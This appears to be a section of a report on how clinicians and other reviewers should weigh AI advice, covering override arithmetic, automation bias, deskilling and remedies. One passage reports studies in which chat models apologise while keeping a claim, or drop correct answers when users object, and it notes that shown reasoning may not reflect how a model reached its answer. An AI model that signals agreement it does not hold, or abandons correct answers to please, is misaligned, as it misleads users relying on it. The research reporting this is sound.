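Suppose a system answers a yes/no question correctly in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides it in 100 cases picked at random. The system was right in about 90 of those, and her override makes them wrong. It was wrong in the other 10, and her override makes them right. The final decisions are right in 810 + 10 = 820 cases, so accuracy has fallen from 90% to 82%. More generally:

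accuracy after overrides = system's accuracy + share overridden × (1 − 2s)

where s is the system's accuracy in the cases that she overrides. In the example this is 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 1.8) = 0.82. The result improves on the system only if s is below one half, which means that an override helps only when it is more likely to be right than the system is on that case. This is a demanding condition. The system errs in 10% of cases overall, so the reviewer has to pick out cases where it errs at least five times as often as usual. If she manages this and 60 of her 100 overrides are right, accuracy rises to 92%.

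Grove and Meehl used the same reasoning to infer how often clinicians' overrides were right. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. Since clinicians did no better overall, they can't typically have been right in more than half of their disagreements. Some of those disagreements probably were real broken-leg cases, in which the clinician knew a decisive fact that the formula lacked, but clinicians lost more accuracy than that gained them by weighing ordinary facts inconsistently in the rest.

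Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overriding a formula, and the broken leg example shows what would meet it. A formula predicts that a man will go out, but he is in a hip cast. Anyone can see the cast, and a man wearing one almost certainly won't go out. A parole board member's sense that a prisoner "seems unmotivated" doesn't meet the threshold, because another member might not see it and nobody knows how strongly it predicts reoffending. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians' deliberate overrides made predictions more accurate.

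The formula assumes only two possible answers. With six possible diagnoses, a doctor who correctly rejects the AI's choice can still pick another wrong one. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is seriously misleading in the hospital example. Only 30% of the alerts are right, but if missing a deteriorating patient is more than about two and a half times as bad as checking a stable one unnecessarily, the nurse should act on an alert even though it is probably wrong.

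### When people decide with an AI's help

Most people who override an AI have seen its answer first. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by how widely the scores vary. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

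The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this, with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
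| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the override arithmetic well. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

Two popular remedies, showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average. Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better, might be more promising, but only 3 of the experiments tried it, and the gain they found could have been due to chance. Results varied widely between experiments and many tasks were artificial, so the averages can't predict how a particular hospital's doctors will do with a particular system.

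Most of those experiments predate the use of LLMs in medicine, but later trials have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without access to an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the LLM had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, though that figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. This result counts against the assumption that a doctor with an AI must be better than either alone.

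Other trials have found more benefit from combining doctors with AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* asked 92 physicians open-ended questions about what to do for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians using GPT-4 also took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor did. In both cases, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

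The way an AI presents its advice also matters, because a list of possible diagnoses helps only if the doctor can choose well among them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors who saw such a list were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI, which was not a significant gain.

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on an article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology company, and Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. In a survey that EMARKETER cites, 99% of physicians said that physicians should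 keep final authority over AI recommendations. Both sides have something to gain, so neither the three writers' confidence nor the physicians' near-unanimity is much evidence about accuracy.

The trials give only limited support for using AI alone. A person working with AI may do as well as the AI alone, even if they don't clearly beat it. Older models also did much worse in other tests. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies in which generative AI was right 52.1% of the time and expert physicians did 15.8% better, though systems have improved a great deal since.

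Written cases also leave out much of what a doctor could contribute. Somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them up, so the doctor and the AI have the same information, and the patient can't add anything that was left out. These trials are a reasonable test of who reasons better from shared evidence, and AI does well at that, but they don't measure how often a nurse at the bedside notices something that the software never received.

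### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. One reason is that people are often less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a human's, even if the machine makes fewer. The evidence is mixed, though, and in some studies people prefer an algorithm's advice, a preference researchers call algorithm appreciation.

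Aversion is an attitude, while under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, and either can occur without the other. A doctor who dislikes all software does no harm by ignoring a bad program, and a doctor who likes it may still keep her own wrong answer out of habit. In the study of 46 physicians, those who had been wrong when the LLM was right kept a wrong answer about 36% of the time. That is under-reliance, but it doesn't prove aversion, because they might have ignored a human colleague just as often. To show aversion, a researcher has to give people identical advice and vary only whether it appears to come from a machine.

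Doubting a machine can also be reasonable. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) traces physicians' scepticism about LLMs largely to the lack of visible evidence behind the models' conclusions, and a doctor might well be as sceptical of a stranger's unexplained diagnosis. Her doubt becomes a bias when she applies a stricter standard to the machine than to herself. Grove and Meehl give the example of clinicians who refuse to use a formula because nobody has validated it at their clinic, yet rely every day on their own judgment, which nobody has validated there either.

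A patient who deteriorates because a nurse dismissed a correct alert is no better off than one who deteriorates because a nurse trusted software that failed to raise an alert.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with human experts. If someone knows much more than you about a subject, you could let her judgment replace your own reasons or weigh it alongside them. Linda Zagzebski defends the first option, called preemption. A patient who follows this view believes her cardiologist's report that her heart is healthy and sets aside her own theory about the twinge in her chest.

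A machine can be an authority in this sense only if authority doesn't require beliefs. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to explain its reasons. On a functional view such as Rico Hauswald's, a source is an authority because it is better placed to provide reliable knowledge, so some AI systems could qualify in narrow fields even if they believe nothing. Lange uses a broader definition, which also requires the user to recognise that the source is better placed, but he too doubts that authority requires beliefs.

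The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a doctor answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, a system does so 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 34% of cases. The system will be right in 27% and the doctor in 7%, so when they disagree the system is right about four times in five. Unless she can recognise some of the cases in that 7%, sometimes following her own opinion when they disagree will lower her overall accuracy. People who weigh their own reasons alongside the system's answer also risk counting evidence twice, as when a nurse treats a patient's fast pulse as extra support for an alert that already takes the pulse into account.

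Lange raises three objections. A user may have a relevant reason that the AI has missed, and its impressive record may lead her to assume that the AI took it into account. People can also become stuck with a bad authority, especially if the same systems shape what they read and hear. Finally, a doctor who discards her own reasons in favor of an unexplained output is left with no understanding of the case.

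He proposes that an AI's output should count as one reason among others, which philosophers call a total evidence view. In his version the user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders that deference if:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the AI;
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees; or
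- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Most of the time, this user will act just as a believer in preemption would. But she keeps looking for exceptions, so she is still using the AI as a tool.

The last exception is too easy to meet. The college counsellors had plenty of information that the equation lacked, but that information didn't make them better forecasters. The exception would be safer with Grove and Meehl's threshold, so that the user departs from the AI only for a fact that she can establish reliably and that would clearly change the answer. The exception for validated fields is useful because it can rule out deference before anyone considers an individual case.

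### When a doctor and an AI disagree

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) sort earlier proposals into three approaches. The doctor can defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another doctor for a second opinion. If the question has a right answer, we can calculate when each approach works best. The table assumes a yes/no question, a second doctor who is as accurate as the first, and errors that are unrelated to one another.

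| Rule for disagreements | Doctors right 70%, AI right 90% | Doctors and AI all right 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the first doctor | 70% | 90% |
| Ask a second doctor | 87% | 97% |

If a doctor always overrules the AI when they disagree, or always defers to it, the decisions are the same as if only one of them had examined the case. A second opinion is very valuable when the doctors and the AI are about equally accurate, but it slightly reduces accuracy when the AI is much better. The 97% figure is optimistic because doctors who trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes.

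Pozzi and colleagues think that none of these rules works for every disagreement, and illustrate this with an invented case. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. An AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, because similar patients did best on them. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient closely without drugs. The patient seems stable and, after bad experiences with blood thinners, is worried about bleeding. Studies disagree about whether such small clots need treatment, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

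The disagreement is useful here because it shows that the doctor and the AI have different information. Dr Parker can ask whether PE-TER used the history of bleeding, and the patient can learn that similar people usually did better with the drug. Neither the doctor nor the AI is necessarily wrong. The table also doesn't apply, because the best treatment depends partly on how much this patient minds each risk.

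### Being able to give reasons

Suppose Dr Parker follows PE-TER and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient will want to know why she chose the drug, and "the computer recommended it" sounds like an evasion. Pozzi and colleagues link accountability to being able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment. Those reasons are difficult to reconstruct when an AI gives only a verdict.

A machine's good record can itself be a reason to defer to it. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds, and whose doctor replies that the patient is unique and shouldn't want to be a statistic. No one would accept that answer. If, among a thousand similar patients, PE-TER's recommendations had led to fewer deaths and bleeds than doctors' own choices, Dr Parker would have a better reason to follow them than many doctors have to follow their instincts.

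A doctor who defers to an AI because of its record with similar patients must still decide which patients count as similar. Meehl used his own chance of dying within a year as an example. It depended on whether he was counted as a man of 75, as a man of 75 with a damaged heart valve, or as one who also walked five miles a day. Each group gives a different and correct figure. The doctor therefore needs some judgment to decide whether the AI's record covers her patient, even if she then defers to it completely.

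A track record is a weaker reason to defer to a machine when someone has a right to contest the decision. If a benefits agency stops a family's payments and explains only that its software is right 90% of the time, the family can't tell whether the agency has the wrong income on file. They need to know the facts behind their own case. The need for reasons doesn't always rule out deference, but it limits deference where the affected person must be able to correct a mistake.

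### Questions of value

A machine's good track record can justify deferring to it only on questions that have a right answer. Whether a clot will grow is such a question, and the answer can be checked, at least in principle. But whether a lower risk of dying from the clot is worth a higher risk of bleeding depends on what the patient cares about, and an AI's error rate cannot show that it answers this better than she does.

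Many decisions require both a prediction and a value judgment. A parole board has to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and Grove and Meehl's evidence suggests that it should usually rely on a tested formula for this. It also has to decide how much risk to the public justifies another year in prison, which data about reoffending cannot settle. A user can therefore defer to an AI about what will probably happen without deferring to it about what to do. This is harder when the AI gives only a recommendation, such as PE-TER's "full dose", because the recommendation combines a prediction with a judgment about which risks matter most.

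Experts can sometimes grade answers to questions that have no single correct answer, as they did in the trial of management decisions. A high grade in that trial means that an answer matched what a panel of doctors considered good practice. That is useful to know, but the answer may still not match what a particular patient wants.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tested LLMs on questions about which reasonable people disagree. In 1,980 discussions, groups of five LLM agents debated 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people meet to debate public policy. Because the questions had no right answers, he measured whether agents with similar views on the considerations also ranked the policies similarly, a sign that a group understands what it is disagreeing about. This consistency increases in successful human assemblies, but it rose only slightly in the LLM groups,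 mostly on practical topics and less on ethically contested ones. The LLMs' discussions were as respectful and well justified as people's, but started with only about a third as much variety of opinion.

Flechtner concludes that LLMs can support people's reasoning about moral questions but shouldn't replace it. The study looked at LLMs talking to each other, so it doesn't show how well one would advise a person. But it suggests that someone who asks several chatbots about a moral problem and gets the same answer each time shouldn't treat their agreement as strong evidence that the answer is right.

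### A record for this use

Someone who believes in preemption needs evidence that the system outperforms the people who would otherwise decide, while someone who wants to keep the power to override it needs evidence that her overrides are right more often than the system is in those cases. Both need a record of how the system has performed in the same setting and on the same question. A developer's test elsewhere is a poor substitute, since the hospital software's share of correct alerts varied widely even between wards.

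Such a record can take little extra work to keep. Grove and Meehl point out that clinics make predictions every day anyway, so a trainee or a supervised clerk could tally the hits and misses over a few hundred cases. To test overrides as well, the deployer should record the reviewer's opinion before she sees the output, the system's recommendation, her final decision and the outcome. Without her first opinion, nobody can tell whether she agreed with the system or deferred to it.

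Testing a reviewer's overrides takes more cases than testing the system, because the reviewer overrides only some of them. If 60 of 100 overrides are right, the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, so the sample is barely large enough to show that overrides help. A reviewer who overrides one case in ten will need about 1,000 cases to reach 100 overrides.

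## How over-trust produces errors

A system's answers affect where a reviewer looks for errors and what she concludes. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output, and it affects how much weight she gives an answer. Complacency, as described by AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, is a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. The two often occur together, but a nurse can examine every alert carefully and still believe false ones.

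### False alerts and missing alerts

Too much trust leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on wrong output, and an omission error when they fail to act because the system flagged nothing.

In the hospital example, the software sends alerts for 950 stable patients. If a nurse checks one of them, finds him well and moves on, she loses a few minutes but makes no error. She makes a commission error if she has him sent to intensive care because the software flagged him, even though he is sitting up with normal readings. Another 100 patients deteriorate without an alert. If one of them is grey and breathless and she walks past because his name isn't on her screen, she makes an omission error.

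Commission errors can expose patients to treatment they don't need. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that wrongly read electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

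Omission errors can stay hidden when a system helps overall. Suppose that nurses without the software notice 60% of deteriorating patients, or 300 of the 500. With the software, they catch the 400 it flags. If they stay as watchful as before, they also catch 60 of the 100 it misses, for a total of 460. If they relax and notice only 30 of those 100, the total is 430. That is still far more than 300, so the overall improvement hides the 30 patients whom nurses now miss but would have caught without the software.

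Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both errors in a 1999 experiment with students on a simple flight simulator. All the students had accurate gauges to watch, and some also had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them. They did worse at monitoring than the students without it. None of the students were pilots, and their mistakes had no real consequences, so the experiment shows that both errors happen but not how common they are in a cockpit.

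### How the errors arise

One explanation is that people stop looking for evidence once they have an answer. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they already have. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite a similar habit among Google users. Fewer than 1% of those who see an AI summary of their search results click a link to check it against the source. Many of those searches are probably unimportant, so the figure doesn't show how often a doctor would check a dose.

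People also check less when checks rarely find a problem. Of the 8,650 patients in the hospital example who trigger no alert, 100 deteriorate, so a nurse who visits them finds one in trouble about every 87 visits. If the developer improves the software until it misses only 10 patients, she will find one about every 856 visits. As the software improves, the remaining checks become duller and harder to justify to a busy ward, and alertness tends to fade during long stretches when nothing happens, which AHRQ calls "vigilance decrement". Checking less is partly a sensible use of time, since the nurse has other patients and the software is usually right about these ones.

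Missing prompts can affect trained specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. They examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. Among cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The prompts changed where readers looked only when the prompts were wrong. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample was very small and the researchers deliberately chose an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong.

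Anchoring can cause errors even in someone who is paying full attention. When people see an answer before they form their own, they tend to start from it and adjust too little. A radiologist who sees the label "probably benign" may examine the whole image and still judge a faint shadow by whether it is bad enough to overturn the label. AHRQ notes that a plausible suggestion can make less obvious diagnoses harder to think of, and that clinicians tend to examine an output less thoroughly when it confirms what they suspected.

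Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this kind on 27 radiologists, each of whom rated 50 mammograms. The rating scale, BI-RADS, runs from normal to highly suspicious. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build up trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

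| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist therefore rated only two or three of the 12 misleading cases correctly. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares good advice with bad advice. A radiologist without advice would probably have scored somewhere in between, so only part of the gap is harm from the bad advice. Real products make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

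The same thing may happen with human advisers. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, which some believed came from an AI and others from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy about equally in both groups. Automation bias may therefore be largely an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure. But a faulty program can mislead more people than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that bought it.

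Another cause is diffused responsibility, in which each person assumes somebody else is checking. The nurse relies on the software, the doctor assumes the nurse has examined the patient, and the developer assumes a clinician will catch the software's errors. Two checks are valuable only if they are independent. In the example, the software misses 20% of deteriorating patients and a watchful nurse misses 40%, so if they work independently, both will miss only 8%. If the nurse examines only patients with an alert, the hospital has one check, although its managers believe it has two, and the share of deteriorating patients missed rises to 20%.

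### Wrong advice and trained professionals

The nurse in the hospital example gets a simple alert, but many real tools give a percentage, which leaves more room for judgment. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested such a tool with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant read ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

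Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages compare performance based on concern ratings, not the share of patients the participants got wrong. Nearly all the participants were students, and they read about patients they couldn't examine, so they may have relied on the prediction more than a nurse at a bedside would.

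Most worryingly, nurses did worse with the algorithm on some cases that they handled easily without it. They should have been able to correct its mistakes, but they followed its misleading predictions and rated emergencies as non-emergencies, and the reverse. Morey and colleagues found that the nurses did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. They argue that the nurses were still trying, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patients. If so, telling nurses to concentrate harder won't help much.

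Newer AI systems can also fail on easy cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A reviewer who saves her attention for the hard cases, as she naturally would with a human colleague, may therefore miss errors in the easy ones.

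A randomised trial found that physicians trained in AI were still vulnerable to LLM errors. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. They reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group saw error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

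The physicians who saw the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did so. Like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers compared bad advice with good advice, so their result shows that errors in an LLM's advice carry over into physicians' answers, but not that these physicians would have done better without an LLM.

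*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct advice made a right decision ten times more likely. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

These experiments measure the effect of wrong advice, but total harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose misleading suggestions lower an inexperienced radiologist's accuracy by 60 percentage points on the cases where they appear, as in the 2023 experiment. If 2% of suggestions are misleading, her overall accuracy is only 1.2 points lower than it would be with perfect advice. The real loss could be larger, because someone who rarely sees an error may be less prepared for one. It could also fall mostly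 on one kind of patient, if the system keeps misreading the same kind of case.

AI can improve detection overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women that Sánchez describes, readers with AI support found more breast cancers than the usual pairs of readers. Sánchez notes that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials and the evidence of harm from small or weaker studies, and that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits. The lack of strong evidence of harm is therefore only weak evidence that AI is safe. Bengio and colleagues include risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and say that evidence on AI's risks in general is slow to emerge and hard to assess.

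### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a problem that develops slowly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when something goes wrong, which is the hardest part of the job. But people keep their skills by doing the routine work, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may be least prepared when she has to take over.

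Researchers call this loss deskilling. Unlike automation bias, it can affect decisions made when the AI is switched off. It may also affect memory. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, and AHRQ suggests that clinicians who let software write their notes may recall less about their patients.

The first direct evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some clinics use AI that draws a box around possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, studied 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4%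 of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may have kept it but looked less carefully because they were used to waiting for a box to appear.

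Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. Across the trial's 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers measured how often the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
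| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The inexperienced group saw older patients with more symptoms in the last phase, and the apparent lasting gain in its 36.3% result almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such differences.

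Timing may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using the AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI much, since it didn't help them find more growths.

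The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced group, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14. The Polish study found a sign of deskilling and the Norwegian trial did not, but neither followed doctors through years of daily use of AI.

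A deployer can look for deskilling by occasionally testing its staff without the AI. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose tracking deskilling by dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between tests. They tried their measures only in a computer simulation, but the idea is simple enough to use. Every six months, the hospital could give nurses ten past cases without alerts. Past cases are safer than live ones because switching off a useful alert on a ward could harm a patient.

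### What makes an answer look authoritative

Many older systems showed a number or a light, whereas an LLM writes paragraphs that are just as fluent when the content is wrong. NEJM Clinician calls this danger a "fluency trap". In people, fluency often comes with knowledge, since someone who has never treated a disease usually struggles to talk about it at length. Fluency is a much less useful sign of knowledge in a machine that can write at length about anything. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

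Stated confidence has a similar effect. Lack and colleagues cite research in which people relied on how confident a witness seemed even when the testimony contained contradictions. A confident tone is useful only if confident answers are right more often, and a user who sees one answer at a time can't easily check whether they are.

Many recent models also generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and this usually makes the answer more accurate. The user may see this text, a summary of it, or just a label such as "analysing". The text resembles a person thinking aloud, but studies have found that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and a summary is even less direct evidence of how it did so.

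Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning encourages deference in two steps. First, it makes the system seem to think, and so seem capable of taking over a judgment. The user then defers if she also believes that the system knows more than she does. They don't test this account experimentally, but they cite evidence that even a random explanation unrelated to the output can raise people's trust. They conclude that AI literacy courses should teach people not to ask models for their reasons.

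That advice seems too strong. A stated reason can be useful even if it played no part in producing the answer. Suppose an LLM recommends a normal dose of a drug "because the patient's kidneys are healthy", and the doctor knows they are failing. The doctor can spot the mistake from the stated reason, however the model arrived at the dose. The danger is greatest when a reason is persuasive and the user has nothing to check it against.

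Users can also question an answer, and the reply may affect how much they trust it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied such replies from 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered questions on subjects such as health, law and history. The researchers then sent scripted objections that offered no evidence, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 replies.

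The models used polite or agreeable language in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. They softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. A third of replies contained an apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim. A user who reads "You're right to question that, and I apologise" might reasonably think the model has dropped its claim when it has only repeated it.

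GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Models often sent the user to someone else when the question called for health advice (57% of replies) or legal advice (49%), but rarely when it concerned a fact (6%). An LLM sorted the replies, and two human experts who labelled a sample agreed only 69% of the time on what had happened to the claim, so small differences mean little. The study also didn't test how real users react.

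Given these results, objecting to an answer is a poor way to check it, since a model may drop a correct answer or keep a wrong one. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and became less accurate as a result. The user learns more by asking for something she can check elsewhere, such as the guideline page or lab result the answer depends on.

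### Remedies and their costs

A remedy for over-trust should help people tell good advice from bad, so that they reject more wrong advice without also rejecting much right advice. General suspicion reduces over-reliance, but like overriding a system at random, it makes people reject mostly correct answers.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is a direct response to anchoring. Sánchez includes it as an untested proposal in a description of well-judged reliance. People who decide first can still benefit from AI, since doctors in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues gained from it whether they saw its answer before or after making their own decision.

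Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may not protect people much. The 46 physicians in the study of citations had already answered each question alone, yet they still deferred to most of the LLM's wrong answers that came with a supporting citation.

The time needed depends on which error the hospital wants to prevent. The nurse could guard against false alerts by assessing each flagged patient before opening the software's details, though she would already know that an alert exists. At four minutes each, 1,350 patients take 90 hours. Guarding against missing alerts requires her to assess patients the software hasn't flagged, and assessing all 10,000 would take about 667 hours. Nurses do rounds anyway, so much of this time is already scheduled. The hospital would lose the protection if it bought the software and cut the rounds as a result.

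Explanations are the most popular technical remedy, but the evidence for them is disappointing. In the nursing study by Morey and colleagues, adding notes on the patient's vital signs to a prediction didn't significantly change the results. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that LLMs' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased answers greatly reduced that benefit, and extra step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

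One reason is that many explanations are approximations, which separate software computes after the model has made its prediction. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. An explanation could still help if it makes the prediction quick to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that plain-language explanations can help physicians verify a diagnosis. A box around a spot on a mammogram shows the reader where to look, and she can judge the spot in seconds. Checking a paragraph that argues for a rare diagnosis may take her as long as making the diagnosis herself. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this.

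Confidence displays aim to separate good advice from bad more directly. On average, they made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific version, designed for a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. It combines the LLM's usual accuracy with a coloured signal of confidence for each case. Only the colours can help a physician decide which answers to doubt, and only if the LLM is wrong more often when its confidence is low. A green signal on a wrong answer would probably make a physician more likely to accept it, so a deployer should check the colours against its own past cases before showing them to anyone.

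The physicians in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the damage. Training may also help people use good advice, since *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that LLM support helps physicians more when they have had AI training. Expertise in the task seems to offer some protection, as it did for the most experienced radiologists. But Morey and colleagues warn that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

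In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in practice, as Sánchez points out, a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for ignoring a right one. Fear of blame can then lead her to choose whichever option is easier to defend, which may often be agreeing with approved software.

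Rules about paperwork can add to that pressure. Under the US state law mentioned earlier, judges must record a reason only when they depart from the risk score's recommendation, so following the score is always less work. Sánchez supports a more even-handed rule that requires clinicians to record a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. The reason can't simply be that the system recommended it. Spending half a minute typing a reason for each of the hospital's 1,350 alerts would take about 11 hours. A busy nurse may soon start pasting the same sentence into every record, so somebody would have to read a sample of the records.

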